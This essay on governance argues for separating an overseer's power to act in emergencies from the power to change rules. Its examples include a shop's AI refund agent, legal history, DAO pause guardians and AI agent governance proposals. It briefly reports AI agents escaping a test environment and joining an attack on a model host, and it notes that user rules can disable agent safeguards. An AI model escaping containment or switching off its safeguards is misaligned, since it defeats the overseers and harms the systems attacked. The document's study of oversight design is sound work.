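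For each incident without a stop, Perez asked whether a stop had been possible. In 340 cases, someone had the means and the authority but did not use them. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126. COMPAS, a program that scored defendants' risk of reoffending, is an example of missing authority. American courts used it in bail and sentencing decisions for years after critics had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew. Neither the courts that heard challenges nor anyone else halted it.

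The 506 cases are weaker support for giving people more freedom to act than they first appear. Most concern deepfakes, fraud, biased scoring and similar harms, not situations in which a rule stopped an overseer from intervening in a system they controlled. The missing authority would often have belonged to a court, a regulator or a platform.

The pattern reverses for systems that resemble the shop's agent. Perez classed a system as agentic if it pursued a goal over several steps and acted on the world with little supervision, a definition that includes driverless cars and patrolling robots. Among agentic systems where something was missing, it was authority in only 5 cases and technology in 30. For physical harms, authority was missing in 20 percent of cases. Permission to break a rule is of little use to an overseer who lacks the technology to intervene.

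Having authority also does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a railway station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Anyone present could have pressed the marked stop button, but riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before an employee pressed it. The man died ten days later. The 340 unused stops are the same broad type of failure, and giving overseers a free hand does not fix it.

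A case from July 2026 is better evidence for acting first. OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. If Hugging Face had needed consent from the agents' owner, it would have had to wait four days. But Hugging Face was defending its own systems, which it could do without anyone's permission.

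The study's figures deserve some caution. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 percent of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 percent. Agreement on feasibility scored 0.32 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, though Perez points out that this measure can understate agreement when most cases fall into one category. Disagreements were resolved under rules fixed before the full set was settled, and Perez decided the disputed cases that involved agents or physical harm. Perez also rechecked 24 hard or important cases on which the models had agreed and changed five, which suggests that both models can make the same mistake.

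The split between authority and technology is even less reliable. Perez has no agreement rate for it, and the coding rules counted deepfakes and similar content as gaps in legal authority. A reader who thinks the main obstacle is screening such content automatically would count many of the 506 cases as technological gaps instead. The breakdown by type of system was also exploratory, and the models were less consistent in judging how autonomous a system was. The database itself leaves out failures that nobody reported and probably many that someone quietly stopped in time. The 80 percent therefore describes only the catalog, and the rate for all AI failures could be quite different.

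Perez also surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three of those are aimed at a system in operation: the EU AI Act, an older Korean law on information services and Vietnam's AI law. The EU Act gives no public authority the power to use the built-in stop. The Korean law lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, unless the recipient has good cause to refuse. Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to act after a serious incident, which can mean suspending the system, and lets state agencies order a suspension.

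None of the forty gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may restart. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two models, it relied on export controls. Existing AI law therefore gives supporters of a free hand little to draw on, either for the power to act or for the reckoning afterwards. The nuclear rule is a better model because it covers both.

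### Reviewers who know how it ended

A reckoning can go wrong if reviewers judge a breach by its result. In experiments published in 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to judge decisions such as a surgeon's choice to operate. People rated the same decision as better when it had turned out well, even though the decision-maker had known the same things in both versions.

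Suppose that well-judged breaches of the shop's rules end well nine times in ten, and reckless ones six times in ten. A manager who looks only at results will punish one in ten of the good decisions and excuse six in ten of the bad ones. If nobody reviews supervisors who stick to the rule, their safest course is to leave the customer without a hotel, even though they are free to break the rule.

The NRC had similarly found operators "understandably reluctant" to act against their licenses, even in emergencies. It promised to punish a departure only if the action was "unreasonable considering all the relevant circumstances" of the emergency. It expected to disagree with some operators' decisions without punishing them. The words "immediately apparent" in the rule also help, because reviewers must consider what the operator could see at the time, so an alternative that an engineer discovers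 after a week of calculations doesn't count against the operator.

Recording the reasons for a breach before the outcome is known also helps. The eCFR requires plants to report a departure from technical specifications as soon as practical and within an hour, when nobody may yet know how the emergency will end. The shop could ask its supervisor to record the reasons before the payment goes through, then give the reviewer the file as it stood at that moment, without the result. The reviewer would have to examine every breach to catch those that turned out well only by luck, because a customer who got an unjustified refund is unlikely to complain.

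The collision regulations deal with the other half of the problem, the safety of doing nothing. Under Rule 2(a) of *COLREG*, nothing in the rules excuses neglecting a precaution that good seamanship or the special circumstances require. A captain who holds course into an avoidable collision cannot rely on the rule that required it. But Bozzi (2024), in *With Eyes Open into the Jaws of Death*, explains that a ship with the duty to hold course may abandon it only as a necessary and proportionate response to an immediate risk. The captain therefore has to answer for either choice. A shop could copy this by reviewing some of the cases in which a supervisor kept to the rule and a customer suffered for it.

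These measures reduce the problem but don't remove it. "Reasonable" is a loose standard, and a reviewer who knows about a disaster can't easily set that knowledge aside. The 1982 proposal conceded that it gave operators little guidance on when to depart from the rules and set no standards for when to punish them, and it invited public comment on both.

Even a fair review comes after the money has been sent, and it does little to deter someone who no longer cares about the job. A supervisor who plans to resign on Monday could send $2,000 to a friend on Saturday night and falsely record it as help for a customer stranded without a hotel.

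## The case for power to act without power to change the rules

A dishonest supervisor who also controls the settings page does not need to lie. On Saturday night the supervisor raises the agent's refund limit from $500 to $2,000, has the agent pay a friend, and puts the limit back a minute later. On Monday, a reviewer who compares each refund with the limit in force at the time finds nothing wrong.

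People who want to separate the two powers would let the supervisor approve the $2,000 but give control of the settings page to somebody else. The supervisor could still steal, but the records would show the payment as an exception to a $500 limit, with the supervisor's name on it. Anyone who thinks supervisors should act freely and be reviewed afterwards also has good reason to want this separation, because the review needs a standard that the supervisor could not change.

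The two sides disagree about what an honest supervisor should be allowed to do. People who favor giving supervisors a free hand might let a trusted one raise the limit first and explain later. Those who want to separate the power to act from the power to change the rules would not allow this, even for a supervisor they trusted.

### Both powers in the same hands

The classic argument comes from the French political writer Montesquieu, in a chapter of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) reprinted in Fordham University's Modern History Sourcebook. He describes political liberty as the peace of mind that comes from believing oneself safe. He thinks nobody can have it where the same ruler or assembly both makes and carries out the laws, since they may "enact tyrannical laws, to execute them in a tyrannical manner".

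The danger comes from letting the same people make laws and carry them out. An official who wants to do something cruel but can only carry out laws has to find one that permits it. If legislators can't enforce the laws they make, they have to hand a cruel law to somebody else, who may apply it to them and their friends.

In *Federalist 47*, a 1788 essay defending the proposed US Constitution, James Madison called the accumulation of all powers in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny." But he was answering critics who complained that the Constitution mixed the powers of different branches. He replied that Montesquieu objected only to one branch holding the whole power of another. A president could veto bills without holding the whole legislative power. By the same reasoning, a supervisor can have some say in how a limit works in practice without having the power to change it.

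Madison also doubted that a written division of powers would hold by itself. According to the University of Louisville's *On the Separation of Powers and Checks and Balances*, the *Federalist* essays describe such divisions as "parchment barriers" that need other forces to back them up. *Federalist 51* proposes giving each branch the means and the motive to resist the others, so that ambition counteracts ambition. In the shop, a staff handbook rule against supervisors using the settings page is a parchment barrier if their login still opens it.

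### Suspending a law and excusing someone from it

English lawyers argued over nearly the same distinction in the 1680s. When a king suspended a law, it stopped applying to anyone, but when he dispensed with it, he excused a particular person and left it in force for everybody else. Raising the shop's limit is like suspending a law, and approving one $2,000 refund is like dispensing with it.

James II, a Catholic, wanted Catholic officers in his army, but the Test Act of 1673 required officeholders to swear certain oaths and take Anglican communion. Sir Edward Hales held a colonel's commission without having done so. His coachman, Arthur Godden, sued him for the £500 that the Act offered to informers. Historians generally regard the suit as an arranged test case. Hales produced a dispensation from the king. James had removed several judges who would not support him, and in *Godden v Hales*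 (1686) the court ruled for Hales. Chief Justice Edward Herbert reasoned that the king could dispense with penal laws in particular cases for necessary reasons, and that he alone judged what was necessary.

James went on to excuse many more Catholics, and in 1687 he suspended the laws against Catholics and Protestant dissenters altogether. Parliament passed the *English Bill of Rights* (1689) after he fled. Its first charge against him is that he used the powers to excuse people from laws and to suspend laws, and its second is that he prosecuted bishops for asking to be excused from cooperating.

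In the Bill of Rights, however, Parliament treated suspending laws differently from dispensing with them. It declared suspending laws by royal authority illegal without Parliament's consent, but declared dispensing with them illegal only "as it hath been assumed and exercised of late", which left older dispensations alone. A later clause barred new dispensations from a statute unless the statute itself allowed them.

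This history only partly supports allowing single exceptions while forbidding rule changes, because Parliament objected to James's single exceptions too. James had decided alone whether to make an exception and whether his reason was good enough, and *Godden v Hales* did not limit how often he could do so. Parliament responded by leaving the power to make exceptions to whoever wrote the rule. A shop can do the same by writing into its $500 limit that a supervisor may approve more in a single case but must record why. The American nuclear rule already works this way.

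### A dictator for six months

In the early Roman Republic, a consul could respond to an emergency by naming a dictator. The appointment was for a stated task, such as fighting a war or holding an election, and lasted six months at most. In Livy's history, the dictator Cincinnatus defeated the enemy and resigned on the sixteenth day. A few dictators proposed laws, as Quintus Hortensius did in about 287 BC, but the citizens had to approve those laws by vote.

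Sulla was also a dictator, but with no fixed end date and with the task of writing laws and putting the state in order. A law of 82 BC gave him this role after he had taken Rome by force. He enlarged the Senate, stripped the tribunes (officials who protected ordinary citizens) of most of their powers, and published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, named the difference in *Dictatorship* (1921). A commissarial dictator is commissioned to defend the existing constitution and may break many rules, on the understanding that they will apply again once the job is done. A sovereign dictator sets out to create a new constitution. A supervisor who pays one $2,000 claim is commissarial in this sense, and would still be if the claim were $20,000.

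The history of Germany, Schmitt's own country, shows how little the distinction guarantees. US Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson described it in an opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Germany's constitution after the First World War let the president temporarily suspend individual rights, without parliament's agreement, when public order was in serious danger. Governments of all political views used this power more than 250 times in 13 years. Then Hitler persuaded President Hindenburg to suspend all of those rights, and they were never restored.

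Jackson compared this with France, where only parliament could grant emergency powers, and with wartime Britain, where ministers had enormous powers but Parliament could dismiss them. He admitted that the comparison might be inconclusive, but it suggested to him that emergency powers are compatible with free government only if they are controlled by someone other than the person who uses them. A supervisor who may exceed the limit "until the problem is over" and also decides when it is over would fail that test.

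### Steel mills, a tax break and a deportation

In *Youngstown*, the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of most of the country's steel mills. He had ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take them over in April 1952, during the Korean War, a few hours before a national strike. He told Congress the next morning, and Congress did nothing.

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, held that the president's authority had to come from a statute or from the Constitution, and found it in neither. In 1947 Congress had considered letting the government seize businesses in labor emergencies and had rejected the idea. Another statute provided for seizure, but the government called it "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Black concluded that Truman's order worked like a statute, because it set the president's own policy rather than carrying out one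 set by Congress, and told an official to write further rules for it.

Yet Truman's order dealt with a single dispute, so an act can amount to lawmaking even if it happens only once. Black judged the order by whose policy it carried out. A supervisor who pays a stranded customer's hotel bill to honor the shop's promise to meet valid claims is carrying out the shop's policy, but she is making policy if she pays because she thinks the shop ought to be more generous. Her case for paying is weaker still if the managers discussed hotel bills last month and decided against paying them.

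*Clinton v. City of New York* (1998) is a finer test of the distinction between acting and changing the rules. The Line Item Veto Act let a president sign a bill into law and then, within five days, cancel particular spending items and tax breaks in it. President Clinton canceled a provision that freed New York from a disputed Medicaid debt, which the state estimated at up to $2.6 billion, and a tax break that would have helped farmers' cooperatives buy food-processing businesses. The Court held, six to three, that canceling part of a law amends it, and that a president cannot amend a law alone. It made no difference that Congress had willingly given him this power or that he had followed the Act's procedure exactly.

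The government pointed to a tariff law of 1890, which the Court had upheld. That law directed the president to suspend duty-free treatment for coffee, sugar and a few other goods from countries that taxed American farm products unfairly. Justice John Paul Stevens found three differences:

- The suspension depended on something that had not happened when Congress passed the law. Clinton's cancellations rested on conditions that Congress had just considered.
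- Once the foreign tax appeared, the president had a duty to suspend. Clinton could cancel or not, as he liked.
- Suspending the exemption carried out Congress's policy, while canceling an item rejected it.

The stranded customer's case meets this test quite well, because the card rule's author probably never considered such a case and the payment serves the rule's purpose. By contrast, a customer who simply wants more than $500 raises nothing that the limit's author failed to consider. But the supervisor is allowed, not required, to pay the stranded customer, so the shop trusts the supervisor more than Congress trusted the president in 1890. The shop could narrow that gap by listing circumstances in which a supervisor must pay.

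Justice Antonin Scalia, who dissented in part, saw no real difference between canceling an item of spending and declining to spend the money, which Congress had often let presidents do. The Court answered that no earlier law had let a president change the text of a statute. That distinction is rather formal, but it is easy to apply to software, where anyone with access can check whether the refund setting has changed. Scalia's point still applies to the shop, though, because a supervisor can abolish refunds without changing the setting by rejecting every request.

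The separation also binds the rule-makers. Jagdish Chadha overstayed a US student visa, and in 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation because it would cause him extreme hardship. A statute let either house of Congress reverse such a decision by a vote. As the Supreme Court recounted in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the House of Representatives reversed the suspensions for Chadha and five others in December 1975, without a debate or a recorded vote, on a resolution that members had not seen in print.

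The Court struck down the procedure. Congress had handed these decisions to the Attorney General, so it "must abide by its delegation of authority" until it changed the law in the ordinary way. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result for another reason. He thought the House had acted like a court by deciding that one person did not meet the legal standard, without giving that person a hearing or a lawyer.

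By that logic, a manager who sets the refund limits and dislikes a supervisor's payment should change what supervisors may do in future, not reverse the payment. This protects a customer who has already booked the hotel. But the principle is awkward for AI oversight, because someone senior may urgently need to undo a bad decision. The Court accepted that its answer was clumsy, and said the framers had ranked other values above efficiency. A shop may rank them differently, and could let a second person hear appeals against a supervisor's decisions, preferably someone who does not also write the limits.

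### How far an emergency power reaches

Even an overseer who never changes the rules may claim that an emergency permission covers more than it was meant to. The US Supreme Court decided such a dispute in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). In 2025 President Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit and imposed tariffs under a 1977 statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency. One tariff on Chinese goods rose from 34 to 84 percent, and to 125 percent the next day.

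On 20 February 2026 the Court held, by six votes to three, that the statute does not authorize tariffs. The statute's list of powers has nine verbs and mentions neither tariffs nor duties. Taxation belongs to Congress, and the government could not name another statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. The government argued that a president who may ban imports outright must have the milder power to tax them. The majority answered that tariffs raise revenue, which makes them "different in kind, not degree" from the listed powers. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting with two colleagues, thought tariffs had been an ordinary way to regulate imports since the country's founding.

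A shop could have the same argument about fees. Suppose a supervisor who may refuse suspicious refunds starts charging customers $50 to process them instead. Nobody gave the supervisor the power to charge a fee, even one that most customers would prefer to losing the whole refund. The fee would also give the shop a reason to find more claims suspicious.

The Court decided the case by interpreting one statute, so the ruling settles little about emergency powers in general. Chief Justice John Roberts discussed those powers and repeated Jackson's warning that they "tend to kindle emergencies", but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains in *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* that the parts without a majority are not binding precedent.

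Roberts also observed that dozens of emergencies under the 1977 statute are still in force. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis, more than forty years ago.

*Chadha* is part of the reason declared emergencies are so hard to end. Congress had originally reserved the power to end one by a resolution of both houses, which the president could not veto. The Court struck down this kind of legislative shortcut, so Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto. A president with the support of just over a third of one house can therefore keep an emergency going indefinitely.

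### Making the power run out

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, would reverse the default, so that an emergency ends unless legislators vote to continue it. Ackerman (2004) made the case in *The Emergency Constitution*, and an article in The American Prospect gives the time limits and required majorities. A president acting alone could declare an emergency for only a week or two. A simple majority of both houses could then extend it for two months. The next two-month extension would need 60 percent, the one after that 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent.

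With two weeks of unilateral power at the start, the 80 percent threshold applies after about six and a half months. From then on, a little over a fifth of the legislators can end the emergency by withholding their votes. The article's figures are only illustrative. The underlying idea is much older. In a footnote to *INS v. Chadha*, the Court quoted Madison's prediction in 1787 that lawmakers worried about the difficulty of repeal would put time limits on doubtful laws so "as to require renewal instead of repeal".

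Supporters of separation need something like this, because some emergencies are too big to handle one exception at a time. If a fault in the shop's payment system charged 3,000 customers $700 too much on a Saturday evening, the supervisor would need 100 hours to approve the refunds one by one, at two minutes each. Somebody has to be able to raise the agent's limit that night so that customers don't have to wait for those individual approvals.

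Someone other than the supervisor, such as an on-call finance manager, could raise the limit to $700 until noon on Sunday, only for refunds related to this fault. Extending the increase until Monday might require a second signature, and extending it for the rest of the week might require a third. If everyone forgets about it, the limit automatically returns to $500.

Rising thresholds suit problems that ought to end. If the shop starts selling more expensive goods, it would be silly to collect more signatures every week for a limit that everyone agrees is right. The shop should change the limit permanently by the ordinary route. Needing more signatures each week would at least push it to do so, though it could also push the shop to drop a precaution that is still necessary but has become tiresome to renew.

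### An exception every day

One objection to the distinction is that enough exceptions add up to a new rule. Suppose the supervisor approves one $2,000 refund every day. The agent's limit is still $500, and each approval is a single act. But after thirty days the shop has paid $60,000, which is $45,000 more than the agent could have paid on the same claims.

Then someone posts online that asking for a human gets you $2,000. Soon the supervisor receives forty such claims a week and approves all of them. The shop now pays $80,000 a week, as if the supervisor had raised the limit, even though the limit on the settings page has not changed.

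The remaining difference is that a person looked at every claim and could have refused it. How much that matters depends on how carefully the person looked. A supervisor who gives each of the forty claims ten minutes spends 6 hours and 40 minutes a week on them and will probably catch some fraud. If each claim gets fifteen seconds, the review takes ten minutes a week, and the supervisor is just applying a $2,000 limit by hand. As a rough test, if a colleague could predict the decision from the type of claim without opening the file, the supervisor is following a rule, even if the settings page shows otherwise.

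Repeated exceptions can also be right. If thirty customers bought the same faulty heater, the thirty refunds are good evidence that $500 is the wrong limit for heaters. The problem is a supervisor who keeps making exceptions without the rule's owner ever hearing about them.

The shop could therefore count exceptions. After five for the same reason in a month, whoever owns the limit would either change it for such cases or declare that the reason no longer counts. The count should run across all supervisors, since ten of them could make three exceptions each without any one of them reaching five. Reaching five should not block the sixth payment, because the sixth customer may be the one stranded without a hotel. Supervisors can still evade the count by describing the same reason in different words, so somebody has to read the reasons now and then.

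The objection shows that keeping supervisors off the settings page isn't enough to stop them from making rules, but it is a poor argument for giving them access. Raising the limit once leaves a single record, whereas granting thirty exceptions leaves thirty, each with a stated reason, so a manager who notices the pattern can stop it.

### A shop is not a state

Montesquieu and Madison worried about rulers whom people cannot easily escape, but a customer who dislikes the shop's refund policy can buy lamps elsewhere. Nobody elected the shop's managers, so the principle that only the people's representatives may make law doesn't apply to the shop. And an owner who sets a refund limit and later waives it does nothing wrong, because the money is the owner's.

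The supervisor is spending someone else's money, so the argument about people who change the rules to permit their own breaches applies to the shop almost unchanged. Separating the power to act from the power to change the rules mainly protects citizens from their rulers in a state, while in a company it mainly protects the owners from their employees, and sometimes the customers from both. Accountants call this separation of duties, which means dividing a process so that no one can both carry out an act and approve or conceal it.

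The case for making rules slowly also applies to shops. A rule will affect future customers, and a supervisor dealing with an angry caller at midnight is badly placed to think about them. Locke's ruler could not wait for a parliament that was not sitting, but a manager on call can change a refund limit in ten minutes. A shop with such a manager therefore has less excuse than a state for letting the same person handle cases and change the rules.

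Madison's rival ambitions are harder to reproduce in a company, because everyone ultimately reports to the same chief executive, who can promote or dismiss both the supervisor and the manager who is responsible for the limits. Requiring three signatures is a weak check if all three signers want to please the same boss. Jackson noticed a similar weakness in governments, where party loyalty can extend a president's control into the branches that are supposed to check it. Software permissions can make up for some of the missing rivalry, and outside auditors for a little more, but neither helps much if the chief executive can change the permissions and dismiss the auditors.

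Separating the roles is also harder for a small business. A shop with two employees cannot staff both roles every night, and for $500 refunds it probably shouldn't try. It could get much of the protection from a log that the night supervisor cannot edit and the owner reads in the morning.

The comparison with a state is closer when the people affected cannot go elsewhere. A company's agent might decide claims for housing benefit, or control the medicine in a privately run prison. The claimants and prisoners then have much the same reason as Montesquieu's citizens to fear an overseer who can also rewrite the rules.

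## How machines, software and AI systems divide the two powers

Red emergency stop buttons have long divided these powers on factory machines. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which is due to replace an older directive in January 2027, an emergency stop must halt a dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. The button stays engaged until someone deliberately releases it, and releasing it must only allow a restart, which takes a second deliberate act. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, also requires a person to reset the device by hand where it was pressed, which gives them a chance to notice if a colleague's arm is still in the machine.

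Anyone within reach may press the stop button, because a needless stop usually does far less harm than a needless start. A shop could treat its AI customer-service agent the same way, letting any employee pause it but only someone who had found out what went wrong restart it.

The Machinery Regulation also restricts rule changes for machines that learn. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. Recital 73 of the AI Act, by contrast, does not settle whether an operator may override a built-in constraint.

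### Pausing a program without rewriting it

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly. Some blockchains run smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money without anyone operating them. A thief who finds a flaw in a smart contract can empty it within minutes, and no bank can reverse the payment. Developers therefore often give somebody the power to pause the contract.

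Emergency powers vary a great deal. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) compares them across DAOs, organizations whose members govern a blockchain project by voting with tokens. It records who holds each power, what it permits, what triggers it, how many people must sign, how long it lasts, and how others can revoke or review it. Recording only whether a DAO has emergency powers would miss the difference between a key that can only pause a program and one that can rewrite it.

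Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, has a "pause guardian", a role held by a small group who must sign jointly. In the second version of its software, the guardian can halt new deposits, new loans, transfers and the seizure of borrowers' collateral. It cannot halt withdrawals or repayments, so customers can still leave. The guardian also cannot lift its own pause. Only the token holders can, through a vote and then a two-day wait, which together take about a week. Rule changes go through the same process, and the wait gives customers who dislike a change time to withdraw their money.

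In September 2021 the token holders approved an update with a bug that let some users claim far too many reward tokens. About 280,000 tokens, then worth roughly $80 million, were at risk. The guardian's powers did not cover rewards, so nobody could stop the payments while a fix went through the week-long process. In the meantime, someone used a function open to anyone to move about 200,000 more tokens into the faulty program.

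The power to pause rewards would have been enough, and the guardian did not need the power to rewrite the program. *Systematizing DAO Governance* explains how a waiting period and the authority to intervene depend on each other. The waiting period gives people time to notice that an approved change is unsafe, but noticing helps only if somebody has the authority to act before the change takes effect.

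Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, has a Security Council of 12 members elected by its token holders. In a security emergency, nine members can change the network's software immediately, without a token-holder vote, but must publish a report afterwards. Token holders need several weeks to make such a change themselves.

| | Compound, version 2 | Compound, version 3 | Arbitrum |
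|---|---|---|---|
| Who can pause | The guardian, at once | The guardian, at once | Nine of 12 council members, at once |
| Who can lift the pause | Token holders, after about a week | The guardian, at once, or token holders | Nine of 12 council members, at once, or token holders |
| Who can change the rules | Token holders, after about a week | Token holders, after about a week | Nine of 12 council members, at once in an emergency, or token holders over several weeks |

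Arbitrum's arrangement has a practical defense. Some flaws stay dangerous until someone repairs the code, and publishing a repair weeks before it takes effect would reveal the flaw to thieves. But the council holds both powers, so the constitutional case for separating them applies in full. The main remaining protections are the number of signatures required, the report and the next election.

### How fast each kind of overseer acts

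In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) collected 705 thefts and failures on blockchains from 2016 to 2026. Emergency powers could in principle have helped in 601 of them, and somebody used such powers in 130. They studied 52 interventions in detail. Fixed groups of keyholders took a median of about 30 minutes to contain the problem. Committees with a limited emergency mandate took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes took days or weeks.

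Votes nevertheless had the highest containment score, 88 percent, compared with 54 percent for committees and 38 percent for keyholders. But there were only five votes and nine committee cases, and most of the votes concerned recovering money after someone else had frozen it. The scores are poor evidence that committees decide better than keyholders. The difference in speed is easier to believe because it follows from how many people have to agree.

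Narrow interventions worked about as well as broad ones. Freezing particular accounts or switching off one feature contained losses at least as often as halting a whole service or network, and was slightly faster at the median. If that holds more generally, an overseer rarely needs a very broad pause power, let alone the power to rewrite the rules.

Having no emergency stop can be expensive. In March 2023 a thief took $197 million from Euler Finance, a lending service that nobody could immediately override, and Euler recovered the money only by negotiating. The blockchain Cardano still leaves emergencies to informal coordination outside its voting system. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) lists what Cardano's designers would have to settle before creating an emergency committee, including how to limit the committee's powers in scope and time, and how an ordinary vote should ratify or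 reverse its actions.

### AgentCity's panel of seven

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) applies the separation of powers to an economy of AI agents with many owners. The agents vote on the rules for each task, software carries out the tasks under those rules, and humans judge disputes. The agents cannot change the foundational rules.

The software automatically freezes an agent if its output strays too far from its recent behavior, or if it makes more than 40 tool calls or sends more than 120 messages on one task. Only a human Override Panel can lift the freeze. Its members may let the agent resume, give it clearer instructions, pass the task to another agent, or cancel the whole mission. Up to this point the design resembles the factory machine, which is easy to stop but must be restarted deliberately.

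But the panel can also amend the constitution and order sanctions, such as confiscating a deposit from an agent's owner. The people who decide whether an agent broke a rule can therefore also change the rule and set the penalty. If members tire of reviewing freezes, they can raise the threshold that triggers a freeze.

Ruan and Zhang place four limits on the panel:

- It needs a quorum of at least five members, and they recommend seven.
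- No member may be the sole approver of more than two decisions of the same type in a row.
- Members with ties to an agent that is taking part may not decide the case.
- Two-thirds of the members can vote to confiscate a colleague's deposit.

These limits achieve some of what separating the two powers would. They make it hard for one corrupt member to keep unfreezing a friend's agent, and they give honest colleagues a way to punish a member who tries. But they do little to restrain a panel whose members agree with one another. Seven honest members who have come to find a safeguard tiresome can remove it, and the agents have no vote on constitutional amendments. Requiring a second body's consent or a waiting period like Compound's would deal with that problem, but a larger quorum would not.

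The conflict-of-interest rule also has a gap. It requires panel members to stand aside when they have a stake in an agent, but it doesn't address the stake every member has in review fees. Members authorize payments from the common treasury, including the fees for their own reviews, though changing the fee rate requires an adjudicator's signature and a published justification.

The quorum also doesn't protect every decision. The rotation rule makes sense only if one member can approve some things alone. If fewer than half the quorum is available and free of conflicts of interest, a senior member chosen in advance may act alone, subject to an audit after the mission. On a panel of seven, that happens once four members are absent or have conflicts. The check is therefore weakest in an emergency, when someone may have good reason to want to bypass it.

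Ruan and Zhang also calculate what it would cost to bribe the panel. For a mission worth *V* and a panel of *q* members, each member deposits *V/q*, and a briber must compensate at least two-thirds of them for the deposits they risk:

cost of bribery ≥ ⌈2*q*/3⌉ × *V/q*

The brackets mean rounding up, so with seven members and a $100,000 mission, each deposit is $14,286, and bribing five members costs at least $71,429. A briber who paid that minimum and could take the whole $100,000 would still gain $28,571, although Ruan and Zhang conclude that bribery would be economically irrational. The briber may also need fewer than five members, because removing a corrupt member requires five of the seven votes, so three colluding members can block it.

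None of this has been properly tested. *AgentCity* describes a planned experiment with 200 agents over 200 rounds, which compares four forms of governance in ten runs each, but the main runs are described as still in progress. Its only results come from small pilots with five agents. In the planned experiment, a program with fixed decision rules stands in for the human judges, and corrupt human owners are outside its scope. Even complete success would therefore provide little evidence about whether the four limits restrain people.

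### Ordinary and protected rules in an office building

Where AgentCity gives one panel authority over its deepest rules, Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, makes some rules harder to change than others. The proposal concerns buildings in which separate AI agents represent the operator, the tenants and the electricity grid. It has two tiers of rules:

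- **Ordinary rules** include keeping rooms between 21 and 26 degrees Celsius. The tenants' agent may raise the upper limit by one degree in return for payment, provided that the system logs its consent.
- **Entrenched rules** include an absolute ceiling of 28 degrees in occupied rooms. Changing it takes notice, the consent of every class of party, and a human's approval.

A separate program called the verifier checks every command before it reaches the equipment. Ghoroghi works through an example set on a summer afternoon. At 13:20 the grid's agent asks the building to cut its demand by 120 kilowatts from 14:00, and the contract allows 60 seconds to commit. The operator's agent proposes letting the rooms warm up. The verifier predicts a peak of 27.5 degrees, give or take 1.2. It checks ordinary rules against the central prediction of 27.5, which is above the relaxed limit of 27, and entrenched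 rules against the top of the range, 28.7, which is above the ceiling. It rejects the command after four seconds, and the building stays on its normal schedule.

The operator's agent then suggests cooling the rooms in advance and letting them warm up less. The new peak is 26.7 degrees, or 27.9 in the pessimistic case. The verifier accepts the plan 47 seconds after the original request. Nobody had to change a rule in a hurry, partly because the refusal listed the limits that the first plan had broken.

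Ghoroghi also offers a test for deciding which rules to entrench. A rule belongs in the protected tier if the worst harm that the parties present could do to absent people by changing it is greater than the worst harm from being unable to change it. By that test, the shop's $500 limit is an ordinary rule, since it mostly protects the shop's own money. The case for protecting the card rule is stronger, because the customer it protects from theft is not in the conversation. But entrenching it would make things worse for the customer stranded without a hotel.

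The verifier binds people too, because every command to the equipment must pass through it. A building manager who takes over the controls is still subject to the 28-degree ceiling. An operator who thinks a refusal was wrong can appeal to human adjudicators, but with 60 seconds to commit, the appeal can usually win only compensation.

Ghoroghi has not built the system. The 1.2-degree margin is an illustration, and real margins are often larger, which would mean more refusals. Mistaken refusals are also harder to detect than mistaken approvals. If an approved command overheats a room, a thermometer will show it, but nobody can measure what a refused command would have done.

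### Who holds the buttons on today's agents

Most people who use an AI agent have no panel or verifier. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) found six recurring design patterns in 22 agent systems. One lets the user interrupt the agent or take over its task. Another lets the user write standing rules, such as when the agent must ask for approval. The two powers have separate controls, but the same user has both. Feng and colleagues warn that some user-written rules could switch off an agent's built-in safeguards, and that systems will need to detect and remove such rules.

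*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) puts the limits on a robot's agent in a separate layer of software, which checks each action, monitors it in progress and can hand control to a person. Engineers can change the layer's policy for a new setting without altering the agent. In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer intercepted 96.2 percent of unauthorized actions. When conditions changed during a task, it reduced the share of cases in which the robot continued unsafely from 100 percent to 22.2 percent.

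Qin and colleagues also tested an approval gate using simulated human approvals, and it blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval. The test is good evidence that software can check whether someone has approved a request, but the same gate would let every request through if a tired supervisor approved them all.

### Delay, deadlock and harmful stops

Elem and Talmon offer a formula for weighing a slower, more accountable overseer against a faster one. The expected cost of an emergency arrangement is

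*C* + Σ *p* × (*T* × *D* + *B*)

where *C* is the standing cost of people's distrust of whoever holds the power, *p* is the probability of each type of incident, *T* is the time needed to contain it, *D* is the damage per unit of time, and *B* is the disruption that the intervention itself causes. The sum runs over all types of incident.

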